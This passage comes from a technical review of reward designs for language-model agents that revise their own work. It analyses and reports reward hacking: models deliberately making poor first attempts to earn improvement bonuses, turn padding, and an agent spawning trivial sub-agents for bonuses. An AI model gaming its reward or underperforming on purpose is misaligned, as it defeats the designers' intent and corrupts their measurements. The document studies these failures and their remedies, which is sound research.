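| Second attempts from a shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then second score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |
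| Shared first attempt, then half the first score and a bonus of 0.1 as well | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 81.1% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to make poor first attempts. The share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8 to 64.5 percent, and Tang and colleagues describe the poor first attempts as a deliberate exploit of the reward. The second charts were no worse than without the bonus, so a reader who checked only the final result would have missed the problem, and one who checked only the share of charts improved would have thought the model had become very good at correcting itself.

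Adding half of the first score stopped the collapse, but the model went back to repeating itself. The formula still gave a small reward for starting slightly badly, since lowering the first score by 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.005 but can add a bonus of 0.10. The results show no sign that the model learned to do this.

Tang and colleagues attribute the repetition to the model's initial lack of skill. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, so repeating the program was the best choice. A model that repeats itself also gets little practice at revising.

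Changing how training sampled the attempts worked better. The model wrote one first version, then eight different revisions of it, and training compared only the revisions. Because the revisions all start from the same first score, subtracting that score doesn't change how they compare, so rewarding a revision's score is the same as rewarding its improvement. A weak first attempt also earns nothing extra, because training doesn't reinforce its text.

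The final recipe has two stages, like SCoRe, an earlier method for teaching language models to correct themselves. The model first practises revisions from a shared start, then trains on both attempts together, with only the second attempt's score as its reward. This gave the highest second score in the table, 86.0, with no bonus for improvement. Adding the bonus and the first score back to the second-stage reward removed most of the benefit, and the model repeated its program 81 percent of the time.

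The final model was also trained on another model's judgement of its charts. It could make use of more turns than it had trained with. Its average score rose from 83.5 on the first turn to 84.8 on the second and 86.5 on the fourth, then levelled off on the fifth.

### The designs side by side

None of these designs rewards everything a user might want from an agent that revises its work.

| Design | What it rewards | What it neglects |
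|---|---|---|
| Last score, for the whole episode | The version the agent ends with | Better versions reached earlier, and which turns helped |
| Best score, for the whole episode | The best version reached | Which turns helped |
| Raw score of each turn | A good version on any turn | Whether the turn improved anything, and failures that lead to success |
| Adjacent difference | Improvement since the previous turn | Keeping a correct answer, and detours that pay off later |
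| Average of improvement and score, in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* | Improving an answer or keeping a good one | Whether an unchanged answer could still improve |
| TCPO, by Liao and colleagues | New records, keeping a solution, and failures followed by success | What a record-setting turn contributes to later turns |
| Discounted sum, by Baronio and colleagues | Many good versions, soon | Whether later versions are any better, and the value of the last turn |
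| Discounted maximum, by Baronio and colleagues | One very good version, soon | Which of the turns before it helped |
| PrimeEcho, by Cheng and colleagues | A good first attempt, or one that is quick to repair | Skill at making repairs, and speeding up a kernel that works |
| Second score with a bonus, by Tang and colleagues | A good second attempt that beats the first | The quality of the first attempt, and the size of the improvement |
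| Revisions of a shared first attempt, by Tang and colleagues | The best revision from a given start | The quality of the first attempt |

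## Do agents trained this way keep iterating until progress ends?

Designers who reward an agent for beating its running best want it to keep working for as long as its score can still rise. Most experiments instead measure either whether a trained agent changes its answer when it gets another turn or whether it succeeds in fewer turns. These two measures can conflict, because an agent that solves every task on its first turn does very well if researchers count turns but very badly if they count revisions.

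Most of the experiments also use a different reward, such as one for a correct final answer or for improving on the previous attempt, so they are indirect evidence about rewarding agents for beating their best result so far.

### Extra turns without training

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, gave four language models 12 turns on each of 50 coding problems, 50 hard math problems and 50 requests for scientific ideas. They did not train the models for this. From the second turn on, each model saw only its own previous output and an instruction to improve it.

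Extra turns mostly made results worse on the coding problems. In the runs that asked for faster code, Claude Sonnet 4 had a pass rate of 90 percent on the first turn, but the pass rates of the stronger models then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth turn. On the math problems, extra turns helped Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Its accuracy, averaged over the different instructions, rose from 6.9 percent on the first turn to 40.5 percent on the last. It reached about 82 percent when told to explain each step in more detail, but only about 34 percent when told simply to improve the solution.

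The models did not see the original problem again or any test results, so their code could drift away from the task. This makes the experiment a severe test of iteration. It also shows the value of keeping the best version, since an agent that could tell which of its programs was best would have kept the 90 percent result.

### Learning to revise at all

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method they called SCoRe to train models to attempt a problem twice without being told whether the first attempt was right. After the first attempt, the researchers told the model that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found.

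Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of 500 math test problems on its first attempt and only 41.4 percent on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers on 4.6 percent of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt didn't teach the model to revise. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. Kumar and colleagues explain that the model can earn equally high rewards on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to give its best answer first and then repeat it. The reward doesn't favour correcting mistakes, although that skill would be more useful on new problems.

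SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for a correct second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. Because the first attempts stay about as flawed as before, the model can earn more only by improving its second attempts.

The second stage trains both attempts. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns $s_1$, and the second earns its own score plus a progress bonus:

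$$r_2 = s_2 + \alpha\,(s_2 - s_1).$$

Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which gives these rewards for the second attempt:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

On average, the bonus for the change between attempts has the same effect on training as multiplying the second attempt's score by 11. The second attempt's reward equals $11s_2 - 10s_1$, but $s_1$ is already fixed when that attempt starts, and training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the $-10s_1$ term has no effect on average. The bonus therefore gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first and to a small penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

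To see which parts of the method mattered, Kumar and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 points |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 points |
| SCoRe without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 points |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |

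The bonus raised accuracy on the second attempt by 1.8 points, or 9 of the 500 problems, which could be chance. The evidence that SCoRe as a whole taught the model to revise is stronger, since the model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed only 7 right ones to wrong. In a separate test on programming problems, a model trained with SCoRe gained 12.2 points on its second attempt, compared with 3.0 for the original model.

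The researchers also gave the math model ten attempts, although it had trained with only two. Its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. They suggest that each revision takes the model further from the kind of answers it learned to revise. The model couldn't choose when to stop, so the test measured how much extra attempts helped but not whether the model would have chosen to make them.

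A model has much less reason to repeat an answer if it has been told that the answer was wrong. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, a program checked each answer and prompted the model to try again only if the answer was wrong and attempts remained. A right answer earned a reward of 1 on any attempt. The researchers trained one copy of a small math model with between one and five attempts per question, and another with only one attempt per question.

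| Attempts allowed in the test | Trained with several attempts | Trained with single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 43.2% |

Repeating a failed answer earned nothing extra, and the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one because the episode ended as soon as it answered correctly. According to the paper, this feedback made ordinary training sufficient, without SCoRe's two stages. With four attempts, accuracy reached 53.8 percent, so most of the gain came from the second attempt.

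Even with this kind of feedback, a model trained only on single attempts may keep repeating itself. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* found that when such a model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70 percent of cases. The paper argues that training on single attempts concentrates the model's probability on a few answers, which makes repetition more likely.

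The researchers then trained models for up to five turns, giving them only a request to try again as feedback. With five attempts allowed, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 88.5 percent of the math problems, compared with 79.7 percent for the same model trained on single attempts. Training with ten turns was no better than training with five.

### Reaching success in fewer turns

The same paper compared three rewards for a correct answer. One stayed at 1 however many turns the model took, another fell by 0.2 with each extra turn, and the third halved with every turn. All three led to similar success rates, but halving the reward cut the average number of actions by about 10 percent.

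The paper takes this as a sign of deeper reflection before each answer. More accurate early answers could also explain the result, even without deeper reflection. The result doesn't show that the model learned when to give up, because every episode ended at the first right answer or at the turn limit. The model could save turns only by answering correctly sooner.

The reward also included a penalty proportional to the share of answers that repeated earlier ones. During training, the share of new answers rose from about 80 percent to more than 90 percent. This is evidence that the model was trying different answers, though not necessarily better ones.

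Episodes were also shorter with TCPO, which gives each turn its own credit, and with MusaCoder, whose reward strongly favours the first attempt. Succeeding sooner is useful, but a falling number of turns doesn't show whether an agent would keep trying on a task it hasn't solved.

### One revision, almost every time

ReflexiCoder comes closer to testing persistence because its model decides how many revisions to make. In a single response, the model writes a program, then reflects on it and revises it, and can repeat the reflection and revision. The model never runs the code, but during training a separate program tests every version and scores it by the share of tests passed.

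Jiang and colleagues turn these scores into a reward with several parts. One part, $m_t$, depends on how the score changed after reflection $t$:

| Change in the score | Value of $m_t$ |
|---|---|
| Rises by $\Delta$ | $\tanh(10\Delta)$, for example 0.76 for a rise of 0.10 |
| Falls by $\Delta$ | $-\tanh(10\Delta)$ |
| Stays at 1 | 0.05 |
| Stays below 1 | −1 |

The function $\tanh$ levels off near 1, so a rise of 0.30 earns almost as much as a rise of 0.90. Training averages these values, weighting each reflection about 22 percent more than the one before.

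There is also an efficiency term. With $s_0$ for the first program's score and $s_n$ for the score after $n$ reflections, it is

$$E(n) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[s_n = 1]}{n} + \frac{s_n - s_0}{\max(1,\ n-1)}.$$

The first fraction is $1/n$ if the final program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The second is the total improvement, divided by a number that starts to grow at the third reflection. For a response in the right format with up to five reflections, the full reward is

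$$R = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_n = 1] + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,m_t + E(n),$$

where the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Longer responses incur a further penalty.

After training, the model made exactly one revision on each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on 1,139 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a harder set. One is also the smallest number of reflections for which $E(n)$ is defined, because the formula divides by that number.

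Jiang and colleagues call this disciplined reflection and say the reward favours a correct first program followed by one brief revision. But the model solved only 36.8 percent of BigCodeBench, so it stopped after one revision on about 720 tasks that it hadn't solved.

The reward helps to explain why. If the program was right from the start, a second reflection that leaves it right lowers the reward by 0.50, because $1/n$ falls from 1 to 0.5. When the program has failed every test both before and after the first reflection, a second reflection raises the reward by about 2.3 if it fixes the program and leaves the reward unchanged if it doesn't. The stagnation penalty enters the reward as an average, so it doesn't grow with the number of failures.

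A model that knew its program was still failing should therefore try again, but ReflexiCoder's model can't see its test results and has to guess. If 37 percent of programs are right and the rest fail every test, a second reflection is worthwhile on average only if it fixes at least 13 percent of the failing ones. The model probably can't fix that many. Without the prompt that asks for reflection, it solved 35.0 percent of BigCodeBench, so reflecting added only 1.8 points, equivalent to about 3 percent of the tasks it otherwise failed. Stopping after one revision may well be its best policy.

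Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the $m_t$ term. It scored 39.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 52.2 percent for the full method. Both models took this test without reflecting, so the result suggests that rewarding progress improved the model's first programs, but it does not show whether the reward made the model revise more.

### Progress within a line of reasoning

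Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, looked for progress inside the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. They divided this text into stretches wherever a word such as "Wait" marked a change of direction. At the end of a stretch, they could interrupt the model and make it answer several times. The share of right answers gave an estimate, $p_j$, of its chance of success after stretch $j$. Progress is the change in that chance:

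$$\text{progress}_j = p_j - p_{j-1}.$$

If the chance goes from 0.20 to 0.50, then to 0.40 and finally to 0.80, the progress is 0.30, −0.10 and 0.40. Each figure is the change from the previous value, so losses are subtracted.

The researchers first measured an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily from one stretch of reasoning to the next when there were only 6 to 10 stretches, but often stayed flat and sometimes fell when there were 41 to 45. In these longer cases, the model kept going even though much of the extra reasoning produced no progress. Interrupting it earlier and taking the most common of several answers worked better.

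Their training method adds a reward for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, training stops the model at a random point in its reasoning and generates a group of responses from there. In half of them, the model answers immediately, and in the other half it continues reasoning. Comparing them shows whether further reasoning was worthwhile at that point. An agent faces a similar decision when it chooses whether to submit its work or take another turn.

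The table gives accuracy averaged over five sets of math problems.

| Starting model | Before this training | Reward for the final answer only | Reward for progress as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues describe the gain as two to three times that from ordinary training, but rewarding progress added only about 1 point in absolute terms. It also made responses slightly shorter. When the researchers combined several answers by majority vote, the model needed 1.2 to 1.6 times less text to reach the same accuracy. Penalising length directly worked badly, reducing the first model's accuracy to 50.8 percent.

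The researchers forced the models to keep reasoning to twice the length allowed in training. They measured how far accuracy fell short of 100 percent, averaged over all the text up to each length. The models rewarded for progress had the smallest shortfall. But this average can keep improving after accuracy has levelled off, because the weak early stretches count for less as the response grows. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were still making progress at the end, or that they would have continued without being forced.

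### Better episodes, worse turns

Training can make an agent better at using several turns without making each turn better. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, an agent trained on a programming task with up to ten turns and earned reward only for the final outcome. During training, its average reward per episode rose by 0.331, while the average share of tests its code passed on each turn fell by 0.097.

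The researchers then put the original and trained models in the same situations and compared their next steps. The trained model did better in only 46.8 percent of the programming cases. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, it did better in 67.3 percent. After these mistakes, it completed the task 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the original model.

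The trained model therefore did better only when it had enough turns to recover. The next table shows the share of programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight episodes. The last column is for a model that trained with a random turn limit on each task and could see how many turns it had left.

| Share of the ten turns allowed | Original model | Trained with the full limit | Trained with varying limits |
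|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

When allowed only a quarter of the turns, the model did worse after ordinary training than with no training. Varying the turn limit during training fixed this and slightly improved the result with all ten turns. It also kept the quality of single turns from falling, probably because a poor early turn is more likely to cause failure when few turns remain.

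These agents became better at recovering from mistakes without any reward for improvement. A terminal reward can therefore teach an agent to use extra turns well, so a bonus for beating the running best is worth adding only if it improves on what a terminal reward achieves alone.

### Continuing while gains remain

Researchers can test whether an agent continues for as long as it can improve only if they let it decide when to stop. In most of these studies, the researchers made that decision themselves.

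| Study | Main outcome measured | What ended the work |
|---|---|---|
| Javaji and colleagues | Change in quality without training | A fixed 12 turns |
| Kumar and colleagues | Revising at all | A fixed two attempts, or ten in one test |
| *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* | Gain from extra attempts | A right answer or the attempt limit |
| *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* | Revising at all, and fewer turns to success | A right answer or the turn limit |
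| Jiang and colleagues | Quality of the code, and number of revisions | The model's choice |
| Qu and colleagues | Accuracy for a given amount of reasoning | The model's choice, except when forced to continue |
| *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* | Success within a turn limit | Completing the task or the turn limit |

In the studies where the model chose when to stop, the results don't show it continuing until progress ended. ReflexiCoder's model nearly always stopped after one revision, including on tasks it hadn't solved. Qu and colleagues' models produced slightly shorter reasoning, but the researchers didn't test whether the models stopped when more reasoning would no longer help.

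Long research tasks would be a better test, because an agent can keep finding small improvements for days. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly edits a program for training a small language model. Its reward is the lowest error so far minus the new error, which is positive only for a new record. However, the agent works in a loop that continues by default, so it never has to decide whether another experiment is worthwhile.

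The paper is also unreliable, so its results are not good evidence that such a reward works. It reports fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 by a method that requires access to the model's weights, which Anthropic has not released. Its formal definition of the reward puts a minus sign in front of the improvement, which contradicts the procedure described later.

None of these studies compares how many turns agents choose to take when trained with a bonus for beating their running best versus only a terminal reward. If the terminal reward is the best score and the starting record is constant, the earlier algebra implies that the bonus could change how many turns an agent takes only through discounting or separate credit for each turn.

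A direct test would let both agents stop when they chose, record their best scores, and then make each agent take several more turns. An agent stopped too early if its score often rose during the extra turns, and too late if it had already spent many turns without improving before it stopped. Counting turns alone can't show this, since an agent that takes few turns may have either finished the work or given up.

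## Can an agent earn more by starting badly?

An agent can earn more by starting badly if its first attempt sets the record it has to beat but earns no reward. Its total reward is then the best score minus the first score, $m_T - s_1$, so lowering the first score raises the total. If the record starts at a fixed value, such as 0 for the original program, the first attempt is also rewarded for any improvement over that value. The total is then $m_T - m_0$, whatever the first score was.

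Suppose an agent can write a version that scores 0.50 on its first turn and improve it to 0.70 on its second. It could instead submit a useless version first and the 0.70 version second.

| Reward rule | Scores 0.50, then 0.70 | Scores 0, then 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the first attempt | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Best score plus gain over the first attempt | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Gains from a fixed start of 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
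| Gains from a fixed start of 0, discount factor 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

With a fixed start and no discounting, the weak start neither increases nor reduces the agent's total reward, but it wastes a turn that the agent might have used to get past 0.70. Discounting makes the weak start worse.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, work out how much a reward favours a good first answer when answers are simply right or wrong. Their model answers a question about a video, then can look at the video again and revise. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $\rho$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $\delta$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

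$$\text{final accuracy} = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a, \qquad \text{average improvement} = \rho - (\rho+\delta)\,a.$$

If the model repairs 30 percent of its wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of its right ones, then 10 more points of first-answer accuracy add 6 points to final accuracy but take 4 points off the average improvement. A reward for improvement alone therefore penalizes better first answers. With the running best, which can't fall, the same 10 points raise the best score by 7 points and reduce the gain over the first answer by 3.

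Even a reward for the final answer weakens the incentive to be right the first time, because revision can fix some mistakes anyway. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on final answers only, its first-answer accuracy on one set of video questions barely changed, from 60.4 percent to 60.3. Revising its answers had lowered accuracy by 0.3 points before training and raised it by 0.5 points afterward. The lack of improvement in first answers is a milder problem than a weak start.

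These formulas assume that the model repairs every kind of mistake equally often. A model that could have answered correctly can probably almost always repair a mistake it made on purpose, so starting badly earns more reward than the formulas predict.

### SCoRe's bonus

SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own answers, adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the change between two attempts. With $s_1$ and $s_2$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards for both attempts add up to

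$$s_1 + s_2 + \alpha\,(s_2 - s_1) = (1-\alpha)\,s_1 + (1+\alpha)\,s_2.$$

The first answer does not affect the total when $\alpha$ is 1, but a right first answer lowers it when $\alpha$ is larger. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and use 10, so the total is $11s_2 - 9s_1$. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn 2. Answering wrongly on purpose would therefore earn more on average even if the model corrected only one mistake in five.

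Training could produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't plan it. Suppose training rewards all the text in an episode according to the episode's total, and the model produces four episodes on one problem. Two contain two right answers and earn 2 each, one goes from wrong to right and earns 11, and one is wrong twice and earns 0. The mean is 3.75, so GRPO would make the wrong-then-right episode more likely, including its wrong first answer, and make the two episodes that were right from the start less likely.

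SCoRe avoids this because it credits each attempt only with its own reward. The first answer's credit is $s_1$, so training still favours getting it right.

This protection depends on the discount factor. If the first attempt also received credit for the second attempt's reward, discounted by $\gamma$, its credit would be

$$s_1 + \gamma\,(11s_2 - 10s_1) = (1-10\gamma)\,s_1 + 11\gamma\,s_2.$$

A right first answer would then lower the total reward at any discount factor above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried a factor of 0.8, but with $\alpha$ set to 1, which gives the first answer a small positive weight of 0.2. The model stopped correcting its answers, which is the opposite failure. They don't report a run that combines a high discount factor with a bonus of 10.

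The results show no sign that agents learned to start badly. In math, first attempts improved by the same amount with the bonus as without it. In programming, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of two problems out of 164.

### ReflexiCoder's reward

ReflexiCoder's model writes and revises a program within one response, and a single reward covers the whole response. The table applies the published weights to a response with one revision.

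| First program | Second program | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every test | Passes every test | 3.75 |
| Passes 90 percent of tests | Passes every test | 2.79 |
| Passes every test | Passes every test | 2.51 |
| Fails every test | Fails every test | 0.75 |
| Passes every test | Fails every test | −0.25 |

A model earns 1.24 more reward for repairing a failed program than for writing a correct one from the start. The efficiency term, which counts total improvement, contributes 1.00 of this, and the term for progress between versions contributes 0.24. Even failing one test in ten at first and then fixing the program earns an extra 0.28. Failing every test on purpose increases the average reward if the model can then repair the program at least 59 percent of the time.

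Jiang and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to a response that starts with a failure, although they say the best rewards go to responses whose first program is correct and needs only one brief revision. Training also gives the same advantage to all the text in a response, without SCoRe's separate credit, so rewarding a repair also reinforces the faulty first program.

We can't tell from the reported results whether the model learned to start badly. Without the prompt that asks for reflection, it scored about 14 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the original model. But removing that prompt also removes the revisions, so the model could write good programs without it and still write weak first drafts when asked to reflect. For responses with revisions, the paper reports the accuracy of the final programs, which a weak first draft wouldn't necessarily lower.

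On BigCodeBench, ReflexiCoder's reasoning before answering averaged 1,842 tokens (short pieces of text) when the prompt asked for reflection and 2,866 when it didn't. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, but less careful first drafts would produce the same pattern. Testing the first programs in responses that contain revisions would show which explanation is right. The reward formula makes it possible to earn more by starting badly, but no one has yet observed ReflexiCoder doing this.

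### Observed cases

The clearest observed case is Tang and colleagues' chart-drawing model, described earlier, which learned to make poor first attempts when it could earn a bonus for beating them.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found the same exploit in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote a program and then revised it without seeing any test results. Their reward for the two attempts is

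$$R = (s_2 - s_1) + \gamma\,s_1 = s_2 - (1-\gamma)\,s_1,$$

where each score is the share of tests passed. They call $\gamma$ a discount factor, but here it sets how much the first score counts.

| Value of $\gamma$ | Reward | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $s_2 - s_1$ | The difference grew, often because the first score fell |
| 0.5 | $s_2 - 0.5s_1$ | The model learned to correct its programs |
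| 1 | $s_2$ | The model didn't learn to correct its programs |
| 2 | $s_1 + s_2$ | Training was unstable |

Cho and colleagues describe the fall in first scores as deliberate, but their evidence is training curves, which show that the scores fell but not why.

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, a weak start can still earn more. Failing at first and then passing every test earns 1, while passing every test both times earns 0.5. Yet the trained model's first programs solved 45.0 percent of a set of Python problems, and its revised programs solved 54.2 percent. A comparison model, whose training optimised only the second program, solved 46.4 percent on the first attempt, so the reward did little or no damage to first attempts.

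The formulas from Lin and colleagues offer an explanation. If programs are either right or wrong, this reward favours better first programs whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $\rho + \delta$. The trained model repaired about 20 percent of its wrong programs and spoiled 4 percent of its right ones, so $\rho + \delta$ was about 0.24. A better first program therefore raises the average reward when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and lowers it when $\gamma$ is 0. This would no longer hold if the model learned to make mistakes it could easily repair.

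Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), two Microsoft researchers, report a third case in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They trained models to stand by correct answers when challenged. The model answers a question, writes an argument against its own answer, decides whether the answer that argument supports is right, and then gives a final answer. In an appendix on reward hacking, they say that the model lowering the quality of its first answer to leave something to correct "has been observed in this codebase". They don't say which version of the reward caused this or how much worse the first answers became.

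The published reward gives the model little reason to start badly. The model earns 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for judging the argument correctly, and 1 for a right final answer. The reward for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the argument's answer were wrong. The model loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a right argument in favour of a wrong answer. The table covers cases where the model judges the argument correctly and ends with the right answer.

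| First answer | Argument's answer | Reward | Reward without the payment for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A weak start can earn at most as much as a right first answer. Even that is unlikely, because the trained models found the right answer only about 4 percent of the time after two wrong ones. If the first answer earned no reward, a weak start could earn an extra 1.0, so the observed exploit may have come from a different version of the reward.

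### Checking the first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng ran three checks for reward hacking. First-answer accuracy didn't fall during training. Models rewarded for judging the argument gave the same final answer as the argument about 40 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a model that went through the same exchange but was rewarded only for its first answer. The share of answers in an unreadable format stayed below 2 percent, with one exception. Only the accuracy check tests for weak starts, and the researchers point out that a model that kept rejecting good arguments would pass all three.

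Rising first-answer accuracy doesn't rule out a weak start, because first answers might have improved more under a different reward. It is better to compare the model with one trained only to get its first answer right. The table gives first-answer accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks, for two starting models.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| First answer only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
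| Reviewing its own answer | 54.2% | 36.9% |
| Judging its own answer, then answering again | 54.9% | 37.1% |
| SCoRe, retrained on the same questions | 55.3% | 32.9% |
| Arguing against its own answer | 55.6% | 36.9% |

The models that learned to argue with themselves gave first answers about as good as, or slightly better than, those of the models trained on first answers alone. This is good evidence that they hadn't learned to start badly, because the first prompt gave them no cue that a revision was coming. In both training and testing, it contained only the question and instructions for formatting the answer, a safeguard that ReflexiCoder's test lacks.

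Only SCoRe's result on Gemma-2 9B looks suspicious, at about 4 points below the other trained models. This version of SCoRe also used a bonus of 10. Abbasloo and Cheng say it had "no discounting across turns", which doesn't make clear whether the first answer also received credit for the second answer's reward. If it did, the algebra above predicts a strong push towards wrong first answers, but the same method improved first answers on Qwen3-8B.

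The shortfall may have more ordinary causes. SCoRe's first stage, which took up 50 of the 100 training steps, keeps first answers close to the original model's. About 5 percent of SCoRe's first answers during training on Gemma-2 9B also had an unreadable format, while the format check found no similar problem elsewhere. Results varied widely between training runs too, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

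### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to start the record from a fixed value. This works well when the task has a natural starting point, such as the original speed of a program the model must make faster. But the total reward then depends only on the best score, with no extra reward for revising, so the model may learn to answer once and repeat that answer.

Rescaling each turn's rewards separately can also weaken the protection. As shown earlier, a tiny gain on the second turn can cancel out a large deficit on the first, so an agent may lose no reward for a weak start even when that start leads to a worse result.

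Another remedy is to reward the first answer too. Adding the first score to the gain over the first attempt gives $(m_T - s_1) + s_1 = m_T$, the same total as a fixed start of 0. SCoRe's bonus would need a larger addition. If training credited the whole episode with the total, the designer would have to add at least $9s_1$ to stop a right first answer from lowering it, and adding exactly $9s_1$ would leave a total of $11s_2$. This removes the bonus for improvement, because the same part of the reward favored both improving on the first answer and starting badly.

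A larger reward than this favors a strong first attempt, as MusaCoder's does, but gives the agent less reason to learn to revise. Tang and colleagues' model went back to repeating itself when they added half the first score to its reward.

A designer can instead penalize the model when its first answers drift from the original model's, as SCoRe does in its first stage. This penalty discourages better first answers as well as worse ones.

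In small models, a penalty on changing the first answer can make training fail altogether. When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first stage, which includes this penalty, to their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward fell to zero. Among the model's wrong second answers, 93 percent were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues suggest that because the two answers were so similar, the penalty also held back the second. Training no longer collapsed when they removed the penalty or first taught the model to make larger revisions.

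A drift penalty may also be too small to prevent a weak start. The usual penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. Suppose the original model gets a problem wrong 40 percent of the time. A new model that always starts with one of those same wrong answers has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. With the weight of 0.1 that Kumar and colleagues used for math in the first stage, the penalty is 0.09. If training credited the first answer with SCoRe's whole total, being wrong and then right would earn 9 more than being right twice. Crediting each attempt separately protects SCoRe much more than the penalty does.

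Separate credit doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the same model writes both answers. Training it to revise can change its first answers even if they receive no credit for the revision. Lin and colleagues therefore reward the first answer only for being right, and increase the weight on this reward if first-answer accuracy falls more than 10 points below the original model's. They also train the model to keep the original model's right answers, and remove the part of each revision update that conflicts with the first-answer update.

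On average across three sets of video questions, this raised first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points and final accuracy by 3.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. The method requires the original model's answers to every training question, a label for each one, and several extra settings to tune. Because the margin is 10 points, first answers could also get considerably worse before the extra weight took effect, so a designer relying on it would still need to track first-answer accuracy.

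## How can padding and counting rules be exploited?

Padding means taking extra turns or evaluations that don't improve the result. If scores are exact and the agent is rewarded only for gains over its best result so far, padding can't increase its reward. Padding can increase the reward if the designer adds a bonus for each new record, applies a nonlinear function to the gains, or rewards the agent for keeping a solution. It can also do so if the evaluator is noisy. Other rules instead reward the agent for stopping too soon.

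### A bonus for each new record

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for every new record to encourage small improvements. An agent that raises its record by 0.30 in one turn earns 0.35. If it instead raises the record by 0.01 on each of thirty turns, it earns 0.30 for the gains and 1.50 in bonuses, or 1.80 in total, for the same final program.

In the program example, the agent could easily split a gain like this by writing the fast version, adding a pause and then shortening the pause a little on each turn. This exploit follows from the formula, but none of the experiments described here shows an agent using it.

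Agents have exploited a similar bonus, though. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on tasks from a text game about crafting items, and let it hand parts of a task to copies of itself, called sub-agents. In one experiment, the agent earned up to 1 for its own task and 0.4 for each sub-agent that succeeded, so three trivial subtasks were worth more than the task itself. It learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after step 40 of 50.

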